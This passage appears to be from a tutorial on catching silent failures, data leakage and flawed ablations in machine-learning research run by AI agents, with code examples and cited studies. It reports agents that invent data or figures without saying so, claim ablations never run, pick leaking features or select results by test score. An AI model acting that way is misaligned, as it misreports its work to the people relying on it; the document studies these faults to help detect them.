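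Data sources can also fail without an error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on services that return an empty result when a search uses a term they don't recognise. The agents tried a different term in 11 of the 94 attempts that ended with no data, and never recovered the data. Most answers included some caution, but 41% wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, and 12% contained an invented figure.

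### A silent fallback in code

A *fallback* is what a program does when its first choice fails. This function loads emails for the classifier and makes some up if it cannot read the file:

```python
def load_emails(path, n):
    try:
        emails = pd.read_csv(path)
    except Exception:
        emails = make_sample_emails(n)
    print(f"Loaded {len(emails)} emails")
    return emails
```

Suppose someone renames the data folder. `read_csv` fails, the `except` line catches the error, and the function returns 8,000 made-up emails for training. It also returns 1,000 made-up emails for validation. The log shows "Loaded 8000 emails", just as it would with the real ones.

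The loss curve gives more away. The *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce. Here it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The training loss might then develop like this:

| Training step | Real emails | Made-up emails from a template | Made-up emails with random labels |
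|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 250 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Validation accuracy at the end | 89% | 100% | 50% |

If every made-up complaint contains the word "refund" and no other email does, the classifier learns that rule almost at once. If the labels are random, the loss stays at 0.69, although a large model could reduce its training loss by memorising the emails over enough passes. Its validation accuracy would still stay near 50%. A researcher who knows that classifiers usually reach about 90% accuracy on real emails should be suspicious of either result.

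The safer version has no fallback:

```python
def load_emails(path, n):
    emails = pd.read_csv(path)
    assert len(emails) == n, f"expected {n}, got {len(emails)}"
    print(path, len(emails), emails["label"].mean())
    print(emails["text"].head(3).tolist())
    return emails
```

The program now stops if a file is missing. It also logs where the emails came from, what share of them are complaints, and the first three emails.

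Partial failures are harder to find. If the stripping function fails on 40% of emails and returns them unchanged, the loss curve looks normal. A true gain of 2 points might shrink to about 1.2, and the researcher would need nearly three times as many test emails to detect it. The program should count these failures and stop if there are more than a few. If the function fails on every email, two runs with the same seed will have practically identical loss curves, which is very unlikely if the classifiers are reading different text.

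### Changes between the edit and the run

Code that was correct when the agent saved it can be wrong by the time it runs. In the overnight AutoResearch run, for example, a linter kept lowering a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3. This wasted hours and, perhaps worse, may have led the agent to discard good ideas. If the best score so far came from a run at 0.5, each later idea had to make up for the wrong learning rate before the agent would keep it.

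The owner's article for O'Reilly compares this to someone editing a database record after a program has read it but before the program writes it back. Databases can guard against that with the same kind of check the owner now plans to add.

Sometimes an agent's edit is never applied. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes agents that edit code with a find-and-replace command. If the search text does not match anything, the command changes nothing but still reports success. In one case, an agent had found the right fix, but its edit silently failed. When the tests kept failing, the agent decided its diagnosis was wrong and switched to a worse fix. A research agent could abandon a good hypothesis in the same way.

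### Checks on the code

The program should print its important settings during the run, after it has loaded every file and option. In the linter case, it would print the learning rate that the optimiser (the part that adjusts the model) is actually using. Comparing the script before and after the edit would catch both the linter problem and the failed find-and-replace, but not an option elsewhere that overrides the script.

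A quick way to test the training code is to train repeatedly on one small batch, perhaps 32 emails. A reasonably large model should memorise the batch and bring the loss close to zero. If the loss stays at 0.69, something is probably stopping the model from learning. In the Dreamer project, a stray command cut off the training signal to part of the model, a kind of fault this test is good at finding. But the test doesn't check whether the data are right. A model can memorise 32 fake emails as easily as real ones, and a program that receives only zero rewards will quickly learn to predict zero.

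The researcher can check the method on data with a known answer. To test the stripping step, the agent could make a set of emails in which only the quoted text gives a clue to the label. A classifier that reads the quoted text should then score close to 100%, and one that strips it should score about 50%. If both score close to 100%, the stripping isn't happening.

Reproducing the baseline's known score before any comparison also tests the full program. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that code that compiles is much weaker evidence than code that reproduces a paper's numbers. The match need not be exact. The existing email classifier scored between 89.8% and 90.7% across five seeds, so a new run at 90.0% would be fine, but 87% would suggest a mistake. Exact matches are often impossible because researchers leave out details. Of the projects the survey covers, 83% share their code but only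 38% share seeds and records of the runs.

Then a reviewer has to find, for each sentence in the written method, the code that carries it out and some sign in the log that it ran. For "We strip quoted text from every email", the reviewer should find a function, a place where the program calls it and a count of the emails it changed. This also catches claims about experiments that never took place. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Chenhao Tan, describes agents that claimed to have done ablations when the code showed otherwise.

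In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra recommend adding technical detail late, verifying every stage, planning for failure and logging everything. They had the agent write and test its code before starting the full run, and they recommend that evaluators read the raw logs instead of the agent's summary. They report that agents had described an average error of exactly zero as a successful test of the hypothesis. The remedies are sensible, but Trehan and Chopra did not test them separately. Their one successful project also involved no model training, which made it easier to build.

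Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these checks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of software bugs. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix on every attempt, and all five were wrong. Its five fixes for the same bug were also much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs. This comparison overstates the agreement a little, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to have something in common, but five similar fixes can clearly all be wrong.

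Automatic checks work best on mistakes that someone has already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed silent failures in one working agent system for eight weeks. The system's thousands of tests prevented none of the new kinds of failure, but they stopped 87% from happening again. A person reading the output was the best detector. So when a researcher finds a silent error, it is worth adding a check for it before later experiments build on the same code.

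## Splitting the data and measuring performance

A program can carry out the planned experiment exactly and still report a higher accuracy than the model will reach on new cases. The usual cause is data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training or the choice of model, often because one ordinary line of code is in the wrong place.

### Good results from random numbers

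Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman give the classic demonstration in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generated 50 cases in two equal classes and gave each case 5,000 features, which are pieces of information that a classifier can use. The features were random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would get about 50% of new cases wrong.

They first picked the 100 features that correlated most strongly with the labels across all 50 cases. They then estimated the error of a simple classifier by *cross-validation*, which divides the cases into groups and tests the classifier on each group in turn after training it on the others. The average estimated error was 3%.

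In a sample of 50, a random feature's correlation with the labels varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14, so roughly 100 of the 5,000 features end up above 0.33 or below −0.33. The selection step found those features using every label, including those of cases that cross-validation later used for testing. Together, these weak, accidental correlations were enough to classify nearly every test case.

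```python
# Wrong: selects features using the labels of all 50 cases
X_best = SelectKBest(f_classif, k=100).fit_transform(X, y)
scores = cross_val_score(KNeighborsClassifier(1), X_best, y, cv=5)

# Right: selects features again in each round, from training cases only
model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(f_classif, k=100), KNeighborsClassifier(1))
scores = cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=5)
```

The corrected version gives an error of about 50%, as it should.

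### Preparing the data before the split

Most real data contain some signal and fewer useless features, so the damage is usually smaller. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and correct versions of the same program 600 times, using eight datasets and three types of classifier. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case (such as a complaint) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

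| Mistake | Average rise in AUC, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection before the split | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of test cases in the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling before the split | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling in missing values before the split | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

Scaling and filling in missing values don't use the labels, which probably explains why they did so little harm here. *Target encoding* does use them, because it replaces a category with the average label of the cases in it. For the email classifier, it might replace the sender's domain with the share of that domain's emails that are complaints.

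```python
# Wrong: the complaint rates include the labels of test emails
rates = emails.groupby("domain")["complaint"].mean()
emails["domain_rate"] = emails["domain"].map(rates)
train, test = train_test_split(emails)

# Right: the rates come from training emails only
train, test = train_test_split(emails)
encoder = TargetEncoder()
train["domain_rate"] = encoder.fit_transform(train[["domain"]], train["complaint"])
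test["domain_rate"] = encoder.transform(test[["domain"]])
```

If a domain has sent only two emails, each email's label makes up half of the domain's rate, so the faulty version nearly reveals the label. Sharma tested this with random categories unrelated to the label. The leak added 5.87 points when each category had about two cases and 0.61 points when each had fifty.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular project. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one dataset and almost nothing on another, where the correctly measured score was already close to perfect. Sharma also added the useless features and categories deliberately, and did not test neural networks.

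### Copies and related records

A classifier can get a test case right by remembering it. If a share *d* of the test emails also appears in the training data, and the classifier remembers all of those, its measured accuracy is

*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is its accuracy on new emails. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90.9%, copies of about a third of the test emails would raise the score to 94%.

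Classifiers that can memorise better gain more from having test cases in their training data. When Sharma copied in 20% of the test cases, random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained 2.55 points. Logistic regression, which learns only one weight per feature, gained 0.65.

All the emails in a thread should go on the same side of the split. A reply often quotes the message before it, so deleting exact copies is not enough.

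```python
# Wrong: can put a complaint in training and its follow-up in the test set
train, test = train_test_split(emails, test_size=0.1)

# Right: removes exact copies and keeps each thread together
emails = emails.drop_duplicates("text")
splitter = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.1, random_state=0)
train_rows, test_rows = next(splitter.split(emails, groups=emails["thread_id"]))
```

Sometimes the program itself makes the near-copies. When one class is rare, programmers often use SMOTE, which creates extra cases by blending similar existing ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset on customers who leave a telephone company, describes earlier studies in which researchers used SMOTE before the split. This put near-copies in both the training and test data and inflated the accuracy. Splitting first and creating extra cases only from the training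 data avoids this problem.

### Features that contain the answer

Suppose the email table has a column called `assigned_team`. Staff fill it in after reading each email, and they send complaints to the complaints team. A classifier with access to this column would score almost 100% on old emails and be useless on new ones, because the column is still empty when an email arrives.

```python
# Wrong: keeps every column except the label
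features = emails.drop(columns=["complaint"])

# Right: keeps only what the company knows when the email arrives
features = emails[["text", "sender", "received_at"]]
```

A program that searches for the highest score will tend to choose features that leak information from after the moment of prediction. *LeakBench* (2026) tested this on medical predictions where some of the available features leaked in this way. One program, which added whichever feature raised the validation score most, selected leaking features without being told to. The programs with the best apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit.

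Four language models small enough to run locally also chose leaking features, whether or not the instructions stressed accuracy, though the larger ones chose fewer. Leading models are far more capable and may do better, but an agent's validation score still goes up when it chooses a leaking feature.

The choice of metric affects how visible the leak is. On one set of real patient data, the leak raised AUC by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC is often used for rare outcomes and depends heavily on how many of the patients the model flags are real cases. A researcher who looked only at AUC could easily have missed the leak.

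In text data, the style of an answer can reveal whether it is labeled correct. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in benchmarks of truthfulness and reasoning. The classifier had no way to judge whether an answer was true, but it reached an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. Much of that performance came from answer length. On two other benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA, the same features were barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.525 and 0.509.

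### Tuning on the test set

If a researcher chooses between models by their test scores, the winner's score is partly luck, and no untouched data remain to reveal this.

```python
# Wrong: picks the model by its test score, then reports that score
best = max(models, key=lambda m: accuracy(m, test))
print(accuracy(best, test))

# Right: picks by validation score and uses the test set once
best = max(models, key=lambda m: accuracy(m, validation))
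print(accuracy(best, test))
```

A research agent can tune a model on the test set even when each version of its code looks fine. It may run an experiment, read the test score, change a setting in response and run the experiment again, repeating this overnight.

### Test questions that the model has seen

A language model's training data may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, and a correct split in the researcher's own code cannot undo this.

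*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this problem on 20 benchmarks in four public *base models*, which have completed the first and largest stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The test showed a model a few examples from a benchmark and let it continue. Some models wrote out other test questions with their options and answers.

Its remedy is an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong.

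```python
# Wrong: counts answers that the model may have memorised
score = sum(correct) / len(correct)

# Stricter: counts every leaked question as wrong
score = sum(c and not l for c, l in zip(correct, leaked)) / len(correct)
```

Say a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 140 of those correct answers are to leaked questions. Counting those 140 as wrong lowers its score from 80% to 66%. The lower score may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the 140 without the leak. It may also be too high if the model has memorised questions that it did not write out in the test for leaks. An agent that compares two base models by their ordinary scores may pick one only because it has seen more of the answers.

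An agent with web access can look up a past competition's solutions without having to remember them. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where winners' own descriptions of their solutions can be found by searching. Blocking the competition by name does not fully solve the problem, because a later competition in the same series may reuse the winning code. In their own benchmark, Jin and colleagues therefore let agents learn only from competitions that the target competition could not have influenced.

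### Four tests of automated researchers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether automated research systems make such mistakes on their own. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two public scaffolds that can take a project from an idea to a written paper. Both systems used their default models, except that The AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, to write code. The study dates from September 2025, so its results describe models that are now old.

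Luo and colleagues invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. Each case is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems would choose easy datasets to make their methods look good. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled the list for every run. They showed each system the best existing score for every dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, and asked it to pick four.

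Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without the existing scores. If the easy datasets had always come first, this habit would have looked just like a preference for them.

The AI Scientist leaned towards easy datasets. When it was shown the existing scores, it made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it was not. This does not prove that it chose them to make success easier, because a dataset with a high existing score is easy to do well on but hard to improve on, and the system made its choices before running any experiments.

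To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no leakage. Four runs of The AI Scientist did score between 97% and 100%, but this was because the system had replaced the data with a smaller or invented set. Agent Laboratory also used only part of the data in one run and invented data in another, without mentioning it in either paper.

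This test can catch only severe leakage. Many of the classifiers without leakage scored far below the limit, some close to 50%, so a leak could have added 10 or 20 points to their scores without pushing them over it.

For the test of metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable scores. One was

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets that row right and 0 otherwise. The other score used colours instead. By flipping labels mainly in rows with many shapes or many colours, they could make either score look worse, and then see whether the systems reported only the better one.

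They found no sign of this. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower of the two. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The logs showed that it chose its metric while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used another measure, such as the training loss. Replacing the requested metric is still a serious fault, because the paper may then not answer the question.

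The fourth test checked for *post-hoc selection*, which means choosing what to report after seeing the results. Both systems use a language model to judge which of their experiments is most promising. Luo and colleagues gave this judge five experiments that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test score. They then reversed only the test scores. A judge that ignored the test scores would make the same choices both times.

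| Experiment that the judge chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, test scores agree | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, test scores agree | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both judges relied on the test scores, but The AI Scientist's judge did so much more heavily. Choosing the best of several runs by test score inflates the reported result even when nothing is wrong with any single run. Changing the scaffold so that the judge never receives the test scores is simpler than hoping that a better model will ignore them. Luo and colleagues also found that an AI reviewer was much better at detecting the four faults when it had the logs and code as well as the paper.

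### Why leaderboards reward the error

Newer agents still appear to make these mistakes. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) describes an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks, in which most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or poor validation. Stronger models and more complex scaffolds did not solve the problem, and reported accuracy tended to be higher in solutions with leakage. This evidence is weaker than the experiments of Luo and colleagues because SnipVote is a news digest with AI-written summaries and gives no exact rates.

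If leakage raises scores, a leaderboard will tend to put leaky solutions at the top. If ten equally good agents have scores that vary by luck with a standard deviation of one point, each should come first 10% of the time. If one has a leak that adds two points to its score, it will come first about 67% of the time. Anyone who copies a leaky winner, or trains the next agent to produce similar work, will spread the mistake.

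Whether leakage improves an agent's score depends on who calculates the score. When agents report their own validation scores, any kind of leakage can help them. MLE-bench instead grades predictions against private test labels. On such a benchmark, an agent that selects features before cross-validation mainly inflates its own validation score, which may lead it to choose a worse model and lose points. But an agent can still gain points from a column that contains the answer in both the training and the test data, or from a solution it found online.

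According to Jin and colleagues, the best system on MLE-bench won a medal in 17% of the competitions in late 2024 and in over 60% by early 2026. The leaderboard has since paused new submissions, partly because of concerns about where systems get their knowledge. Leakage does not explain the whole rise. When Jin and colleagues gave an agent lessons from other competitions but withheld solutions to the target competition, its average score still more than doubled.

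### Leakage in human research

People make the same mistakes, often in published papers. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that use machine learning. Reviewers had found problems in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and all 62 in one review of radiology. The total across the 17 fields was 329 papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan revised to 294 in the 2023 journal version.

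By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 papers with leakage, across 30 fields. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they describe this count as a vast underestimate because most papers have never been checked for leakage.

These figures do not show whether people or agents leak more, because reviewers may have looked hardest at fields where they already suspected problems, and the study of agents also counted other methodological failures. The survey does show that agents did not introduce the problem. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* notes that researchers know the basic remedy, which is to do all the preparation inside cross-validation, but rarely apply it in published code. Language models learn from such code and may have learned the mistake from it.

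### Checks and what they miss

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the data before any other step | Encoding, selection or extra cases based on test data | Copies and revealing columns that were already in the data |
| Shuffle the labels and rerun the program | Steps that use the test labels, such as early feature selection | Revealing columns, most copies, memorised answers |
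| Train on one feature at a time | A column that almost gives away the answer | A leak that needs several columns together |
| Search for duplicates | Exact copies and, with a measure of similarity, close ones | Related cases with different wording |
| Split by group or time | Threads, patients or future information on both sides | Connections that nobody recorded |
| Keep the test set out of the agent's reach | Training or tuning on the test set | Leaks in the data or in the model's own training |

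In a label-shuffling check, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels before any other step and runs the whole program again. The email classifier should then score about 50%. On 1,000 test emails, the score should fall between about 47% and 53% in 95% of shuffles. The faulty program in the textbook example would still report an error near 3%, which would expose the leak. If the researcher shuffled the labels only after selecting the features, the error would be about 50% and the leak would go unnoticed.

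A program can pass this check and still have a leak. Shuffling also breaks the connection between `assigned_team` and the label, so a program with that leak would drop to 50% and pass. Two copies of an email will often get different labels in the shuffle, so the check can also miss a leak from duplicate emails.

Agents seldom run such checks unless told to. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gave four coding agents open-ended discovery tasks. The agents kept fairly good records of their analyses but rarely set data aside for testing, even when the data allowed it. They also tended not to check whether their analysis would find a pattern in data that contained none. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose two quick checks that alter the data to test whether the agent can tell signal from noise.

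A separate agent can do some of the checking. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses one that can read the first agent's code and data but cannot change them. It writes short scripts to look for problems, such as a single feature that predicts the answer almost perfectly. It must support each finding with a number it has calculated. It has no access to the test labels, so it judges the method without knowing the final score.

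To split data by group or time, the researcher has to decide what counts as a new case. If the company will use the classifier on replies in threads it already knows, the training data may reasonably include earlier messages from those threads. If it will use the classifier only on new customers, all of a customer's threads should stay on the same side of the split. Agents can get this right. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an agent had to predict whether Reddit comments broke certain rules, some of which did not appear in the training data. It left out one rule at a time and tested the classifier on that rule, which imitated the real task well.

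Keeping the test set out of the agent's reach works even if the agent is careless. The agent develops its program using the training and validation data, then submits it to a separate machine, which runs the program on the test set and records the score. Submitting only predictions would be less safe, because the agent would need the test emails to make them and could read and label the emails itself.

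The separate machine should also limit how many versions the agent can submit. Every score it returns reveals a little about the test set, and an agent that can submit hundreds of versions can tune on those scores without seeing a label. For the final estimate, the company could collect and label 1,000 emails that arrive after the agent has finished, which neither the agent nor the language model behind it can have seen.

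## Designing ablations and controls

A clean test set gives a reliable score for a whole system, but it doesn't show which parts contributed to it. To find out, researchers run an ablation, usually by retraining the system without one part. The result shows how much that part adds to this system, on this data and with these settings, but not why it helps or whether it would help elsewhere.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if nothing else changed, the reduced system had a fair chance to do well, the difference is larger than the variation between random seeds, and the remaining parts did not compensate for the missing one.

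### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose the company now wants to sort its emails into 20 topics. Quoted text causes mistakes, because an earlier message in the thread may be about something else. The researcher adds two remedies. Part A strips out quoted text, and part B gives more weight to the opening lines, since quoted text usually comes at the end. The accuracies are:

| | With B | Without B |
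|---|---|---|
| With A | 80% | 79% |
| Without A | 79% | 70% |

Removing either part costs one point, so an ablation table with only single removals would suggest that neither matters much. Removing both costs ten. A adds nine points when B is missing (79 − 70) but only one when B is present (80 − 79). The difference between these two effects is the *interaction*:

interaction = (80 − 79) − (79 − 70) = −8

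An interaction of zero means the two contributions add up. A negative one means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they work better together. For example, if a model scores 80 with both parts, 71 with either one alone and 70 with neither, removing either part lowers the score by nine points, although the two together add only ten.

An agent that simplifies its code by deleting every part whose removal lowers the score by a point or less could safely delete either A or B alone. If it deleted both based on the same table, the score would drop by ten points.

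Adding parts one at a time has a similar problem, because the part added first gets credit for any gain it shares with later parts. In a sample table from *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small research tasks, the score rises from a baseline of 61.2 to 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with all three modules. The agent has to check the table against the experiment logs. But even if every number is right, A may have the largest gain only because it was added first.

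Another task in the benchmark gives results for six of the eight combinations of three components. The draft paper claims that removing component A lowers accuracy in every configuration. The two missing combinations have component B but not A. One of them is the full system without A, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

Testing every combination of *k* parts takes 2^*k* versions, which is eight for three parts and 1,024 for ten. A smaller design tests the full system, the bare baseline, each part removed alone and each part added alone. That takes 2*k* + 2 versions, or 22 for ten parts. With this design, you would see that A overlaps with something, because adding A to the baseline raises the score by nine points but removing it from the full system lowers the score by only one. You would need more runs to find out which part it overlaps with.

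### Settings that suit only the full system

Now suppose the researcher removes a normalisation layer, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The researcher had chosen the learning rate by trying several values on the full system. Normalisation often lets a network tolerate a higher learning rate, so the chosen value may be too high without it. Trying the same values on both versions gives:

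| Learning rate | Full system | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 79% |
| 0.003 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 58% |

The reduced system reaches 79% with its own best learning rate, so poor tuning caused seven of the eight lost points and removing the layer caused only one.

The original comparison still shows what happens if someone deletes the layer and changes nothing else. The table also suggests that the layer makes the system less sensitive to the learning rate. That could be a good reason to keep the layer, but the paper should then claim easier tuning rather than higher accuracy.

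The full system and the ablated version need the same number of tuning attempts, just as a new method and its baseline do. Agents seem likely to skip tuning the ablated version, which they expect to perform worse, since the agents in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* often failed to tune even their main solutions.

### Size, bundled changes and luck

Removing part of a model usually makes the model smaller too, so a fairer test replaces the part with an ordinary layer that has the same number of weights. If the ordinary layer does just as well, the gain came from the extra size. In the shadow evaluations reported by Kirgis and colleagues, the expert who graded the Personas paper objected that the agent's method had no advantage at equal capacity.

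Ablations also need to account for computing time. An AutoResearch loop trains each model for five minutes, so removing a slow component allows more training steps. The full model might then perform worse even if the component improves each step. If both models instead train for the same number of steps, the full model uses more computing time. Researchers should hold fixed whichever resource the claim is about, or report both comparisons.

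Some ablations unavoidably change several things at once. *CodeTeam* (2026), which describes a team of agents that write software, handles this well by labelling nine of its 13 ablations as changes to a single policy and the other four as bundles, in which an early decision also affects later ones, such as how the system divides its budget. If performance drops in a bundled ablation, researchers cannot attribute the drop to any one of the changes.

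A single run can be enough to show a very large effect. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports an ablation that kept the model, task description and budget fixed but ran each version only once, on 35 tasks. Giving the agent raw logs instead of condensed ones cut its success rate from 89% to 51%, a difference of about 13 tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. But each task is worth almost three percentage points, so a drop of one or two tasks would be little evidence of a real effect.

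Small effects need many runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1² / 1² ≈ 16

runs of each version. An interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two, so detecting an interaction of one point takes about 32 runs of each version. In the email example, five runs each would be plenty to establish the interaction of −8 but too few to establish that A adds a point when B is present.

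### Ablations inside a network

Much alignment research studies what happens inside a model, such as which parts make it refuse a harmful request. As the model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which change with the input, unlike the model's weights. A researcher can overwrite some activations while the model runs and see how its output changes.

Replacing activations in a trained model takes much less compute than training a new model, but the rest of the network can't adapt to the change. It was trained with activations in a certain range, and the replacement value may lie far outside that range.

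Suppose an activation is 11 when an email is a complaint and 9 when it isn't, and that the two kinds are equally common. The next layer multiplies it by 3 and subtracts 27, which gives 6 for a complaint and 0 for any other email. There are three common ways to remove the signal:

| Method | New activation | Result in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −27 |
| Mean ablation | 10, the average | 3 |
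| Resample ablation | 9 or 11, copied from another email | 0 or 6 |

Zero ablation gives the next layer −27, a value that never occurs in normal use. Later layers may then behave unpredictably, and the model may fail at tasks unrelated to complaints. A drop in accuracy would show that the researcher had damaged the model, but not that this activation carried information about complaints. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Its main experiments use zero ablation, so it repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

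Mean ablation keeps the activation near its usual level, here 10, but neither that exact value nor the resulting 3 in the next layer occurs when the network runs normally. Resample ablation uses only values that do occur, but the copied value may not fit the other activations. It works best when the second email differs from the first in only one respect, as when a complaint is rewritten as a thank-you note. If the second email is also a complaint, the activation stays at 11, so the test removes nothing.

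The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference to the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether different neurons in a model serve different subjects, and compared all three methods on the same neurons. In one subject, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and zero ablation by 8.5. In another, mean ablation lowered it by 8.0 points and zero ablation by 6.2. In both cases, accuracy in other subjects fell by less than a point, so the damage was mostly confined to one subject, although its size varied with the method.

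Agreement between methods cannot rule out a problem that they share. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other popular interventions all moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model still behaved as intended.

An ablation of this kind also needs a control. If removing 50 chosen neurons lowers the score by six points, the researcher should remove 50 random neurons from the same layers, several times over, to see how much the score falls without the deliberate choice. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a related control for removing a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many activations. Its plan includes removing a direction that failed an earlier selection test. If that also changed the model's behaviour, the method would probably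 be disturbing the model in a general way.

### Why a steering vector needs a random one

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations instead of removing it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. To make a model more cheerful, a researcher might take its average activations on cheerful texts and subtract the average on neutral ones.

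Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model and change its behavior. Suppose a steering vector lowers the share of requests that a model refuses from 60% to 30%, and a random vector of the same length, added instead, lowers it to 40%. General disruption could account for 20 of the 30 points, which leaves 10 as evidence of an effect specific to the chosen direction.

To make the control, the researcher draws a list *g* of random numbers from a normal distribution and rescales it:

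*r* = ‖*v*‖ × *g* / ‖*g*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The lengths have to match because a longer push usually disrupts the model more. Comparing a long steering vector with a short random one would give the steering vector credit for its length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows that steering with a random direction can itself change a model's outputs. At the two highest strengths tested, a random direction lowered the share of outputs in a "social" category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Deliberate steering had much larger effects, so the main result held, but comparing only with the unsteered model would have misstated their size. A single random vector may also be unusual, so it is better to use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and its main pattern barely changed across them.

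A steering vector can outperform a random one without being specific to its task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two models on simple language tasks, with 64 new prompts for each. They scored each vector on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the effect of copying in activations from a correct prompt at every later layer.

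| Vector, all of equal length | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Made for this task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Random | Between −0.32 and 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Three other meaningful directions | Between −0.32 and 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

In Llama, only the vector made for the past-tense task worked. In Qwen, the past-tense vector easily beat the random one, but the other meaningful directions, including a vector made for another task, worked at least as well. A researcher who used only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to the past tense.

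The vectors were also 26 times as long as the natural change in activations in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length, the vectors had almost no effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the same mechanism.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used two stricter controls: vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors chosen to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all the controls stayed near zero.

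### How well models plan ablations

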